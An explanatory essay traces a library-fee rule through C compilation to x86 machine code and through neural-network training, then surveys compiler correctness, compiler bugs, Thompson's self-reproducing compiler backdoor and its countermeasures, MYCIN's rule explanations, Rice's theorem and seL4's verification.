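# Source code, compilation and the control of AI behaviour

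## From source code to a running program, and from data to a trained network

Source code is the human-readable text of a program that people write and change. A processor, the part of a computer that does the computing, can run only machine code, which consists of numeric instructions, each a few bytes long, in a format specific to one kind of processor. A compiler is a program that translates source code into another form, usually machine code, and should preserve its meaning.

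In the mid-1940s, programmers of the first computers wrote machine code directly, which was hard to correct and ran on only one type of machine. In 1952 Grace Hopper's team at the computer maker Remington Rand wrote A-0, a program that put other programs together from ready-made routines, and called it a compiler. In 1957 John Backus's team at IBM finished a compiler for Fortran, a language for scientific formulas. Historians generally count the Fortran compiler as the first complete one. Most software since then has begun as text in a programming language like Fortran.

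A neural network is a large formula containing numbers, called weights, that determine what output it gives for an input. Networks of the same shape differ mainly in their weights. People rarely choose the weights by hand. Instead, a program adjusts them to improve a score on data or tasks, a process called training. The language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks with billions of weights.

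Compilation and training both produce a file of numbers that a computer can use. A rule small enough to work through by hand can illustrate both processes.

### One function through the compiler

Suppose a library lends books for 14 days and charges a flat fee of 5 for any longer loan. In C, a language from the early 1970s in which programmers still write much of the world's system software, the rule takes one line:

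```c
int fee(int days) { return days > 14 ? 5 : 0; }
```

The line defines a function, a named piece of program that takes an input and returns a result. The word `int` marks a whole number, so `fee` takes a whole number of days and returns a whole number. The question mark and the colon make the result 5 if `days` is greater than 14, and 0 otherwise.

The GNU Compiler Collection (GCC), a widely used free compiler, can take this line through four stages. GCC's *Options Controlling the Kind of Output* lists them as preprocessing, compilation proper, assembly and linking, always in that order. If the line is in a file named `fee.c`, preprocessing pulls in any other files that the source refers to and removes the comments. The result is still C. Compilation proper turns the C into assembly code, a readable notation for machine instructions, in a file named `fee.s`. Assembly turns that into an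 object file, `fee.o`, which holds machine code. Linking joins object files into an executable, a file of machine code and data that a computer can load and run. A programmer can stop GCC after any stage and inspect the output.

The compiler does most of the translating before it produces assembly code. It first splits the text into tokens, the smallest meaningful units of the language. (Clang, another C compiler, does this during preprocessing, according to *clang*, the guide from LLVM, the project that maintains it.) The fee function has 17 tokens: `int`, `fee`, `(`, `int`, `days`, `)`, `{`, `return`, `days`, `>`, `14`, `?`, `5`, `:`, `0`, `;` and `}`. The compiler drops the spaces, which it no longer needs.

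A parser, the part of the compiler that applies the grammar of C, then arranges the tokens into a syntax tree, which records what belongs to what:

```
function fee, takes days (int), returns int
    return
        choice
            test:       days > 14
            if true:    5
            if false:   0
```

The compiler uses this tree to check rules that the grammar does not cover. It looks for a declaration of `days` and checks that C allows a comparison between `days` and 14. If the programmer had typed `dyas` in the test, the compiler would stop here with an error message.

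Next comes an intermediate form, lower than C but not yet tied to any processor. In the notation of LLVM, the compiler toolkit underneath Clang, the function can look like this:

```
define i32 @fee(i32 %days) {
  %late = icmp sgt i32 %days, 14
  %result = select i1 %late, i32 5, i32 0
  ret i32 %result
}
```

Here `i32` means a 32-bit whole number, `i1` a single bit, and `icmp sgt` a "greater than" comparison between numbers that may be negative. Each name receives its value exactly once, which makes it easy to trace where a value came from. LLVM's representation has three forms: a structure in the compiler's memory, a compact file on disk, and readable text like the lines above. The middle layer saves labour because compilers for different languages and processors can share it. Much of the optimization also happens there, as the compiler rewrites the program into a faster or smaller one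 that gives the same results. For instance, if another part of the program calls `fee(20)`, an optimizing compiler can work out the answer in advance and replace the call with 5.

The last part of the compiler chooses instructions for a particular processor. For x86-64, the family found in most desktop computers and servers, a possible result is twelve bytes long:

`31 C0 83 FF 0E 0F 9F C0 8D 04 80 C3`

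Programmers write bytes in hexadecimal, which is base 16 and uses the letters A to F for ten to fifteen, so the byte `0E` is 14. The listing below splits the twelve bytes into instructions and shows the assembly code beside them.

| Bytes | Assembly code | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `31 C0` | `xor eax, eax` | Set the result to 0 |
| `83 FF 0E` | `cmp edi, 14` | Compare `days` with 14 |
| `0F 9F C0` | `setg al` | Make the result 1 if `days` was greater, otherwise 0 |
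| `8D 04 80` | `lea eax, [rax+rax*4]` | Multiply the result by 5 |
| `C3` | `ret` | Go back to the code that asked |

The names `eax` and `edi` stand for registers, which are small storage locations inside the processor. Matt Godbolt, a C++ developer, notes in *Addressing the adding situation* (2025) that, by convention on Linux, the calling code puts a function's first input in `edi` and the function puts its result in `eax`. So `edi` holds the number of days when the function starts.

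The opening instruction, `xor`, combines two numbers bit by bit and gives 0 wherever their bits match. Combining a number with itself therefore always gives 0, so `xor eax, eax` clears the register. At a lower optimization setting, GCC instead uses an instruction that moves 0 into `eax` directly. That instruction takes five bytes, while `xor` takes two, as Godbolt's *Why xor eax, eax?* (2025) points out. x86 processors also have special circuitry that handles the `xor` version with almost no overhead.

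The processor compares `days` with 14 by subtracting 14 from `days`, discarding the difference, and keeping only a few single-bit flags that record, among other things, whether the difference was zero or negative. Oracle's *IA-32 Assembly Language Reference Manual* describes `cmp` this way and adds that programs typically follow it with a conditional jump or a `set` instruction. This function uses `setg`, "set if greater", which reads the flags and writes a 1 or a 0 into `al`, the lowest of the four bytes of `eax`. Because `setg` writes only that byte, the function had to clear the whole register first, and it had to do so before the comparison because `xor`, the instruction that clears the register, also changes the flags.

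That leaves a 1 or a 0, but the library requires a 5 or a 0. The `lea` instruction ("load effective address") is designed to compute memory addresses, often by adding one register to a multiple of another. It does this without reading or writing memory, so compilers also use it for ordinary arithmetic. Here it adds `rax`, the 64-bit register whose lower half is `eax`, to four times itself, giving five times the original value. Godbolt's *Multiplying with a constant* (2025) shows a compiler using `lea` this way twice in a row to multiply by 25.

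For a loan of 20 days, `eax` starts at 0, the subtraction leaves 6, `setg` writes 1, and `lea` multiplies that by five to give 5. For a loan of exactly 14 days, the subtraction leaves 0, `setg` writes 0, and the result after `lea` is still 0.

If the library extends its loans to 30 days, a programmer changes `14` to `30` in the source and compiles again. Only one of the function's twelve bytes changes, from `0E` to `1E`, which is 30. This changes the result for loans of 15 to 30 days and no others. Some edits change more than one byte. The cross-reference of codes in the *x86 Instruction Set Reference* lists one version of `cmp` with a one-byte constant and another with a four-byte constant. A signed byte can hold values only up to 127, so a limit of 200 days would need the longer version, and the instruction would grow from three bytes to six. The fee is harder to spot than the limit because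 no byte in the function has the value 5. The fee comes from the byte `80`, which encodes "the register plus four times the register". A fee of 9 would change `80` to `C0`, for "plus eight times", while a fee of 7 would require the compiler to use other instructions.

The object file `fee.o` contains these bytes and labels them `fee`, but it is not yet a program. Another file, perhaps the one that prints receipts, calls `fee`, and its machine code has a gap where the function's address should be. The linker combines the files, adds library routines and start-up code, and fills in the addresses. When someone starts the finished executable, the operating system loads it by copying its contents into memory and pointing the processor at the first instruction. The processor then fetches and executes one instruction after another until a call to `fee` takes it to `31 C0`.

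Compilation discards much of what the programmer wrote. Comments are removed first. The name `days` disappears because the processor uses only `edi`. The name `fee` stays for the linker to use, but developers often strip it from the finished file. They can also ask the compiler to store names and line numbers alongside the code to help find faults. Nothing in the machine code marks `days` as an `int`, but the compiler chose 32-bit registers and the signed comparison `setg` because of that type. Had the programmer declared `days` as a number that cannot be negative, the compiler would have used `seta`, "set if above", whose code in the *x86 Instruction Set Reference* is `0F 97` rather than `0F 9F`. The compiler also turned the choice between two outcomes into a multiplication. A reader who has only the twelve bytes can work out that they test a number against 14, but not what the number measures.

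Some languages usually rely on an interpreter, a program that carries out source code without first translating it into machine code. Given the fee function, a simple interpreter would build much the same syntax tree and then walk through it at every call, looking up `days`, comparing it with 14 and taking one branch or the other. The processor runs the interpreter's machine code, and the interpreter reads the library's rule as data. A change from 14 to 30 takes effect the next time the program runs, without compilation, but interpreted programs often run ten to a hundred times slower than compiled ones. Many systems combine interpretation and compilation. The standard interpreter for Python, the language in which researchers write most machine-learning programs, first translates the source into bytecode, compact instructions for an imaginary processor, and then interprets those. Other systems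 compile bytecode into machine code while the program runs.

### One neuron through training

Now suppose nobody at the library remembers the rule, but the library still has records of thousands of old loans, each with its length and the fee charged. Training on those records can produce a working substitute for the rule.

The building block is the neuron, which despite its name is a short piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number, the bias. It then passes the total through a fixed function, the activation. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ, bias b and activation f, the output is

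f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

A common activation, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, turns negative totals into 0 and leaves all others unchanged. For example, a neuron might have a single input, the length of a loan in weeks, with a weight of 0.5 and a bias of −1. For a three-week loan, the total is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so the output is 0.5. For a one-week loan, the total is −0.5, so the output is 0. In everyday usage, "the weights" of a network include its biases.

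A layer is a group of neurons that process the same inputs in parallel, and a network usually passes the outputs of one layer to the next. Without the activation, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, whose graph is a straight line. The network could not then match the library's fee, which is a step.

Two layers are enough for that step. The input is now the number of days. The first layer has two neurons with ReLU activations, both with weight 1, one with a bias of −14 and the other with a bias of −15. The second layer has one neuron, which multiplies their outputs by 5 and −5 and adds the results, with no bias and no activation. A loan of 20 days gives 6 and 5 in the first layer, and 30 − 25 = 5 in the second. A loan of 15 days gives 1 and 0, then 5. A loan of 14 days gives 0 and 0, then 0. The network and the C function agree for every whole number of days but differ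 on fractions. For 14.5 days, the network gives 2.5, while C would truncate the number to 14 and charge nothing. Computing the layers in order from input to output is called a forward pass.

Someone who already knew the rule chose those six numbers, four weights and two biases. Training instead starts from more or less random weights and uses a measure of how wrong they are, called the loss. For example, the earlier neuron that takes the number of weeks as input has a weight of 0.5 and a bias of −1. Its target is 1 if the library charged a fee and 0 if it did not. For a three-week loan with a fee in the records, the neuron outputs 0.5 and the target is 1, so the squared error, a common choice of loss, is (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25.

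Gradient descent reduces the loss by small steps. For each weight, the training program works out how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly and the others stayed put; together these slopes make up the gradient. One can check a slope by hand. Raise the weight from 0.5 to 0.51, and the output rises to 0.53 and the loss falls to about 0.22. That is a drop of roughly 0.03 for a change of 0.01, a slope of about −3. Calculus gives the exact values. With output a, target y and input x, the slope for the weight is 2(a − y)x, which is 2 × (−0.5) × 3 = −3, and the slope for the bias is 2(a − y) = −1. (Both formulas hold while the neuron's total is above zero.)

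The program then moves each number against its slope, by an amount that a further setting, the learning rate, keeps small. With a learning rate of 0.02,

new weight = 0.5 − 0.02 × (−3) = 0.56

new bias = −1 − 0.02 × (−1) = −0.98

A second forward pass on the three-week loan gives 0.56 × 3 − 0.98 = 0.70, and the loss falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

The same step also changes the neuron's output for other loans. Before the step, the neuron gave 0 for a two-week loan, which was correct because 14 days is within the limit. Afterwards it gives 0.56 × 2 − 0.98 = 0.14. When the program comes to a two-week loan in the records, it takes another step, which lowers that output to about 0.11 but also lowers the three-week output from 0.70 to about 0.66. Training consists of many such corrections, each of which can partly undo others, and continues until the loss over the records as a whole stops falling by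 much. A single neuron will not fit every loan exactly. A weight of 1 and a bias of −2 would fit both of these loans perfectly but give 2 for a four-week loan, where the target is still 1. That is a reason to use more neurons and more layers. In a network with several layers, the program calculates all the slopes in one backward pass from the loss, a method known as backpropagation, and usually averages them over a batch of examples before each step.

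People write source code both to train a network and to run it. The training code sets the number of layers, the activation, the loss and the learning rate, reads in the data, and carries out the training. In the library's case, this code would not need to contain the number 14, since the limit comes from the records. Training produces a file of weights. To use that file, a computer runs inference software, which people also write and compile, to load the weights and compute the model's outputs.

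A language model produces text by repeating one such computation. The inference software cuts the user's text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list of many thousands, and replaces each with a row of numbers that training has also set. The rows pass through dozens of layers, some of which combine information from different places in the text. The last layer gives every token on the list a score for how well it would continue the text, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If the list had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software picks one token, often by a weighted draw, adds it to the end of the text, and runs another forward pass to choose the next. In training, the target is the token that actually came next in an existing text. The loss is the negative logarithm of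 the probability the model gave that token, so it is about 1.39 if the probability was 25% and about 0.69 if it was 50%. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on scored tasks, making the same kind of small adjustments to the weights.

An AI system in use today contains the products of both processes. Its inference software and the code used to train it both began as source code and went through compilers and interpreters, while training produced the weights that the inference software loads. Most accounts attribute the system's behaviour mainly to the weights, but the weights compute nothing without the software. Which process, then, determines what an AI system does?

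## How far a compiled program does what its source says

Source code gives people control over a program only if the executable behaves as the source requires. A person can check the twelve bytes of the fee function by hand, but nobody does this for the millions of bytes in a web browser. Programmers instead read and change the source, and trust the compiler to translate it correctly into machine code.

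### What a correct compiler preserves

Programmers rely on semantic preservation, which means that compiled code behaves only as its source code allows. An exact definition has to specify what counts as behaviour. For CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, behaviour is what a user or the outside world can observe. CompCert's *Context and motivations* lists whether the program ends normally, stops on an error or runs forever, along with all its input and output. Running time and memory use do not count. The compiled fee function therefore meets this definition, even though it multiplies where the source makes a choice, because it returns the same fee.

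The simplest definition would require the source program S and the compiled program C to have exactly the same possible behaviours. Leroy (2009), in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler*, writes S ⇓ B for "S runs with observable behaviour B", which gives

for every B: S ⇓ B if and only if C ⇓ B.

Xavier Leroy, who led the work on CompCert, considers this too strong to be usable. C often leaves the order of evaluation open. In `f() + g()` the compiler may call either function first, so if both print something, the source allows two behaviours and the compiled program has only one of them. Optimization can also remove an error. If the source divides by zero but never uses the result, the compiler may drop the division, and the compiled program will not crash where the source would have. Leroy's weaker definition permits both:

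if S is safe, then for every B: C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B.

A source program is safe if no possible run of it performs an operation whose result is undefined, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. The compiled version of a safe program does only what its source allows.

According to the theorem in the current CompCert manual, if the compiler translates a source program S without reporting an error, the compiled code's behaviour "improves on one of the allowed observable behaviors of S". "Improves" means that the compiled code does what S does, except that it may do something else from the point where S would have gone wrong. The compiler is free to reject a program, and Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy this guarantee but be useless. The theorem also means that anything people prove about the observable behaviour of the source holds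 for the compiled code.

The condition that S be safe excludes many real C programs. The C standard leaves some operations undefined, and a program that performs one has no defined meaning. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) write in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that the compiler may refuse such a program, or the program may halt abruptly or continue with arbitrary behaviour. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) count 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 standard. They also count 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler chooses from a set of options, such as the order of evaluating a function's arguments.

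Compilers use this to produce faster code. The largest number that fits in a 32-bit `int` is 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to it is undefined. A compiler may therefore assume that this never happens and replace the test `x + 1 > x` with "true". Yang and colleagues found that GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler all did so, even though the same compilers evaluated the largest number plus one as the most negative number. If a programmer had written the test to catch overflow, the executable would lack the check that appears in the source.

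According to Yang and colleagues, the developers of Native Client, Google's system for running untrusted machine code safely in a browser, introduced an undefined operation during a routine reorganization of the source. The operation shifted a 32-bit number by 32 places, and the compiler turned a safety check into an instruction that does nothing. This was not a compiler bug, because the C standard doesn't define what such a shift does and so gave the compiler no behavior to preserve.

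### Bugs in real compilers

Compilers also make mistakes on programs whose meaning is clear. The worst are miscompilations, in which the compiler gives no warning and produces an executable that does the wrong thing. To find such mistakes, Yang and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, some tens of thousands of lines long.

A test script compiles each random program with several compilers, runs the executables and compares their output. Each executable prints a checksum, one number computed from the final values of the program's global variables. Nobody needs to know the right checksum in advance, because executables from correct compilers must all print the same one. If two of three compilers agree, the third is probably wrong. The method works only if every test program has a single meaning, so much of Csmith's 40,000 lines of code goes into avoiding undefined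 and unspecified behaviour. Csmith wraps risky arithmetic in functions that check for overflow, tracks where each pointer can point, and throws away any fragment that fails its checks. A majority of compilers could in theory share an error, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing in which researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of the 79 their highest priority, which is reserved for bugs that block a release. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. For instance, the version of GCC in one release of Ubuntu Linux compiled a comparison of 1 with 255 incorrectly, so the program treated 1 as larger. Programmers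 who suspect the compiler often turn optimization off, but two of the wrong-code bugs in GCC and nine in LLVM appeared even then.

The same study found that errors were rare. In a run of a million random programs, the newest version of GCC produced wrong code for about 0.005% and the newest LLVM for about 0.0002%. Those versions had an advantage, since their developers had already fixed many of the bugs Csmith had found.

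CompCert did better than the others, but it still had bugs. One concerned the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison should give 1, but CompCert's code gave 0. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which the proof did not cover. Leroy later extended the proof to some of that code. Two other bugs produced PowerPC instructions with a number too large for its 16-bit field. CompCert's formal description of the processor had left out this limit, so the proof was valid for a slightly different machine. The assembler caught the mistake. Csmith found no bugs in the middle of CompCert, where optimization happens, after about six years of processor time, though every other compiler had bugs there.

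CompCert's proof still doesn't cover the whole compiler. It consists of 15 proofs, one for each step from the syntax tree to assembly code. A program called a proof assistant rechecks them all. About 90% of the compiler's algorithms have proofs, including all the optimizations, but preprocessing, some early simplifications, assembly and linking do not. Monniaux and Boulmé describe several later bugs in the unproved code. One, in a routine for copying blocks of memory, led to wrong executables on four processor families without any warning. In a variant of CompCert for another processor, the step that prints the assembly code printed "and" instead of the rare instruction "nand", which gives the opposite result.

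GCC and LLVM, the most widely used C compilers, come with no such proof. CompCert's code runs about 10% slower than GCC's at the first optimization level, and GCC has higher levels. Leroy describes an alternative called translation validation, which checks each compiled program against its source instead of proving the compiler correct. No checker can settle every case, so it will sometimes reject correct code, but a proof that it never accepts wrong code gives as strong a guarantee as a proof of the compiler. The lead designer of seL4, an operating system kernel whose source has its own correctness proof, prefers translation validation. Monniaux and Boulmé quote him as saying that the seL4 team cannot be certain that CompCert and their own proofs rest on the same assumptions about what C means.

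Researchers are still finding miscompilations. In *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing*, Ni and Li (2025) had a language model rewrite functions from 146 open-source projects, then joined the results into long test programs. They found 66 bugs in GCC and LLVM, 30 of them miscompilations, and the compilers' developers had fixed 56 of the 66 by publication. *RVISmith* (2025) reports 13 new bugs in how compilers handle vector instructions, which process many numbers at once, on RISC-V processors. In a one-week comparison on the same compilers, Csmith found no bugs. Compilers have probably become more reliable on the kind of code Csmith generates, while newer features have had less testing. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) reports the largest recent count, 122 GCC and LLVM bugs in 72 hours, but the bugs it describes are mainly compiler crashes and failed internal checks, which are much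 easier to notice than wrong code.

Existing programs rarely run into a known compiler bug by accident. In *Proving the Wrong Program*, Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026) count at least 124 miscompilations that LLVM's developers fixed between July 2024 and September 2026 and that could affect programs in Rust, a language whose compiler uses LLVM. They then built 13 existing Rust programs twice for every bug, once with the faulty compiler and once with the repaired one. In 447 of the 552 pairs that built, the two executables were identical byte for byte. In the rest, the code was the same apart from its layout, or the two versions agreed on every input tested. However, someone who knows of a bug can trigger it deliberately, with a change that is correct as source code and goes wrong only in compilation.

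### Thompson's hidden change

A compiler can also produce wrong code because somebody has altered it. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described the best-known case in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). The lecture builds up to the case in three stages.

Stage one is a program that prints its own source code. It cannot simply contain its whole text in quotation marks, because the quotation would then have to contain itself. The solution is to store the text with a gap in it, and to print that text with a copy of itself in the gap. research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), a post on a programming blog, gives an example in Python:

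```python
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The text `s` has a gap at `%r`. The last command fills the gap with `s` and prints the result, which is the line above. Such a program can also contain any amount of extra code and reproduce it.

The second stage concerns compilers written in their own language, as C compilers often are. In C, `\v` stands for a vertical tab, whose character code is 11. Suppose a programmer wants to add `\v` to a compiler that does not yet accept it. The natural line of source would tell the compiler to translate `\v` into `'\v'`, but the existing compiler would reject that line because it contains `\v`. The programmer therefore writes 11 instead, compiles the source, and installs the new executable. The compiler now accepts `\v`, so the programmer can replace 11 with `'\v'` in the source and compile again. The number 11 is no longer in the source, but it remains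 in the executable and will be in every compiler built with that executable.

In the third stage, Thompson used the same method to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. He made two changes to the C compiler. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added code that let a password known to Thompson open any account. When it compiled the C compiler, it inserted both changes, using the trick from the first stage to reproduce them. Thompson could then compile this version once, install it and delete both changes from the source. After that, rebuilding the compiler from its clean source produced the altered compiler again, and rebuilding the login program from its clean source added the backdoor.

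A post on research!rsc describes getting the code from Thompson and running it on an emulated 1970s Unix system. The code consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. From the same clean source, the unaltered compiler produced a 10,724-byte compiler and the altered one produced a 12,918-byte compiler. In the 1970s, Thompson had arranged for another group at Bell Labs to copy the altered compiler. The group noticed something was wrong because a bug in Thompson's code made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself. They eventually ended up with a clean compiler, and Thompson says they never worked out what had happened.

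Thompson's demonstration proves that an executable can contain a backdoor that appears nowhere in its source, and that rebuilding it from clean source may not remove it. Even a careful reading of the source cannot rule this out. The demonstration does not establish Thompson's broader moral, that you cannot trust code "that you did not totally create yourself". Somebody first has to get the altered executable installed. The hidden code, 2,194 bytes in this case, is also visible to anyone able to read the machine code, although Thompson warned that the same trick would be harder to find at lower levels such as the processor's built-in microcode. His version recognized its targets by particular lines of source, so a programmer who happened to rewrite those lines would have disabled it. A second compiler without the hidden change can also be used to expose the altered one.

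### Checking an executable against its source

David A. Wheeler turned that last possibility into a test called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Suppose A is a suspect compiler that supposedly compiled itself from the source code s, and T is a different compiler for the same language.

1. Compile s with T. The result is a new compiler, B. Its bytes differ from A's, because T generates different machine code, but it should do the same job, because it comes from the same source.
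2. Compile s with B. The result is another compiler, C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If compiler A matches its source code s, A and B are both translations of s, so they must give the same output for the same input. Compiling s with A produces A, and compiling s with B produces C, so A and C must be identical. If A contains a hidden change, C will not contain it, because T built B and B built C, and so A and C will differ.

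T can be slow, lack some features, or generate code for another kind of processor, as long as it can compile s. The compiler that s describes must be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. T must also contain nothing that affects this compilation the way A's hidden change does. Wheeler argues that this is a much weaker requirement than trusting T altogether. The defender can choose T after the attack, or even write a small compiler for the purpose, so an attacker would have to corrupt compilers without knowing which ones to corrupt. If a compiler comes from a different parent compiler rather than from itself, step 1 uses the parent's source. Wheeler proved formally that, under the assumptions, a match means that source and executable correspond. He also ran the test on four compilers, including GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

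A match means that people can learn what the compiler does by reading its source. The compiler may still be harmful or have bugs, because a fault in s ends up in both A and C. Wheeler mentions that programs compiled with a 2015 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio contained calls for sending usage data, which the compiler had quietly added. The test would not normally reveal such additions.

The developers of the programming language Go avoid the problem in another way. Their compiler is written in Go, but they always build it with an earlier release, in a chain that goes back to a version written in C. As research!rsc explains, anyone can repeat the whole chain, and no compiler in it has to compile itself, so a change that exists only in an executable cannot stay hidden.

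Comparisons like these require that the same source always produces the same bytes, which programmers call a reproducible build. Reproducible builds are useful for all software, not only compilers, because outsiders can build a publisher's source code themselves and compare the result with the published executable. Lamb (2025), in *free software activities in october 2025*, describes the aim as letting several independent parties agree on whether somebody has compromised a build. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, gives an example of such an attack, in which attackers altered the software company SolarWinds' product during the build. Reproducible builds do not replace Wheeler's test, because everyone who rebuilds with the same corrupted compiler gets the same corrupted executable.

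Reproducibility is hard to achieve because build tools often put the current time, the user's name or a folder's name into the executable, which changes its bytes. Debian, a free operating system that volunteers assemble from many thousands of packages, has spent years removing such differences. According to Sibaud (2026), in *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture*, Debian made reproducibility a condition for entering or staying in its testing branch, which becomes the next release, in May 2026. At that point, about 98% of the packages that are the same for every processor were reproducible (23,371 passed and 414 failed). Those packages consist mostly of scripts, documentation and data, so the figure leaves out most compiled machine code.

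Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates this work, also independently checks Debian's packages. Its server watches for official packages and tries to rebuild them. In April the project reported that the build service for openSUSE, another free operating system, had added support for verifying reproducibility. PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install most of their libraries, is further behind. Cannon wrote that as of August 2026 it had no defined way to do a reproducible build.

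## What reading or proving source code can establish

If the compiler is faithful, the source code reliably describes what a program does, but someone still has to understand it. Rule-based AI systems of the 1970s made this about as easy as it has ever been, because their developers wrote the reasoning as separate rules that a computer could print in English.

### Tracing a conclusion to a rule

MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. Its medical knowledge came to about 450 rules, which the team worked out with specialists. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, use Rule 9 as an example. If an organism is Gram-negative (it does not keep the violet dye in a standard laboratory stain) and round, the rule gives strong evidence that it is *Neisseria*, the group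 that includes the bacteria behind gonorrhoea and one form of meningitis. In Lisp, the programming language of the rules, the conclusion reads

`(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)`

`CNTXT` stands for the organism in question and `TALLY` for how certain the two conditions are. The 800 means 0.8 on a scale where 1 is certain. If both conditions are certain, the conclusion has a certainty of 0.8. If `TALLY` is 0.5, the conclusion's certainty is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

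A separate program, the rule interpreter, worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it tried the rules that draw conclusions about identity. If it could not yet settle one of a rule's conditions, it made that condition a new goal and pursued it through other rules or by prompting the doctor for an answer. It recorded every goal in a tree, along with the rules it had tried and the condition that made each unsuccessful rule fail.

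The doctor can explore this tree with two commands, WHY and HOW. In a sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program displays Rule 37. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under this rule, if the infection also began outside hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of mostly gut bacteria. A second WHY moves up the tree to the rule that needs the family to identify the organism. HOW moves down the tree to show how a condition was established. It names Rule 27 as the source of the condition about oxygen and refers the doctor to their own answer to question 11 for the Gram stain.

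These explanations were accurate about the rules because the interpreter ran the same rules that the commands printed. The team built every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so a new rule needed no separate description. A doctor who disagreed with a conclusion could find the rule responsible, and changing 800 to 600 in Rule 9 would weaken that one inference wherever MYCIN used it. However, the explanation software did not read the interpreter's code. Programmers had written their own understanding of that code into the commands, so a change to the interpreter could have made the explanations wrong.

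MYCIN was still hard to extend. William Clancey, who helped write the explanation software, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that the rules link symptoms to hypotheses but leave out the models of disease that justify the links. For instance, one rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight because it stains growing teeth, but the rule did not include that reason. WHY could therefore never display it, and a programmer adding a new drug could not tell from the rule whether to exclude that drug too. Another rule, about alcoholism, checked the patient's age first so that MYCIN would not ask whether a small child drank, but nothing in the rule explained this order.

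Clancey used to keep a printout of Mycin's rules labelled "What Mycin Knows". He later decided that it held the team's representations of what three particular doctors knew. Reading the printout could establish which rule produced a conclusion, but not whether the rule was medically sound.

### Why no program can check every program

Most software is far longer than MYCIN's rules, so a program that could read any source code and answer questions about it would help. In the early 1950s the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no such program can always succeed. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, the property is undecidable, which means that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

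The proof relies on an earlier result by Alan Turing about the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Suppose a function `halts(p, x)` always answered this correctly for a program `p` and an input `x`. One could then write a program `d` that takes a program `p`, calls `halts(p, p)`, and runs forever if the answer is yes or stops if the answer is no. When `d` is given its own source code, it runs forever if `halts` returns yes and stops if `halts` returns no. Either answer is wrong, so `halts` cannot exist.

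Now suppose somebody had a checker that could decide, for any program, whether it computes the library's fee. Take any program `p` and input `x`, and write

```python
def q(days):
    p(x)
    return fee(days)
```

If `p` stops on `x`, then `q` goes on to return the right fee for every loan. If `p` runs forever, `q` never returns anything. The checker's verdict on `q` would therefore reveal whether `p` stops, which no procedure can do for every `p`. The same argument works for other properties, with a program that has the property in place of `fee`. (If a program that never stops has the property, one applies the argument to the opposite property.)

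The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer's memory is finite, so a checker could in principle follow a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so this rarely helps.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. The fee function, for example, returns 5 if `days` is greater than 14 and 0 otherwise. Those two cases cover every whole number the function can receive, so the proof is complete. The function `q` is difficult only because it contains an arbitrary `p`, and programmers can avoid writing code like that. A checker can also be useful even if it sometimes gives no answer. Alternatively, a person can supply the proof and have a computer check it, which is mechanical even when finding the proof was hard.

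### Proofs about real programs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. A kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows, whatever other programs do, including malicious ones.

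The verification used three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines the effect of each request a program can make, the detailed specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third description is the C code itself. One proof shows that the detailed specification behaves only as the abstract one allows, and another shows that the C code behaves only as the detailed specification allows. CompCert's theorem relates compiled code to its source in a similar way.

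Much of the work went into invariants, statements that must hold before and after every operation. One example is that each item in a certain list points back to the item before it. The team proved more than 150 invariants, and for each one had to show that no operation in the kernel breaks it.

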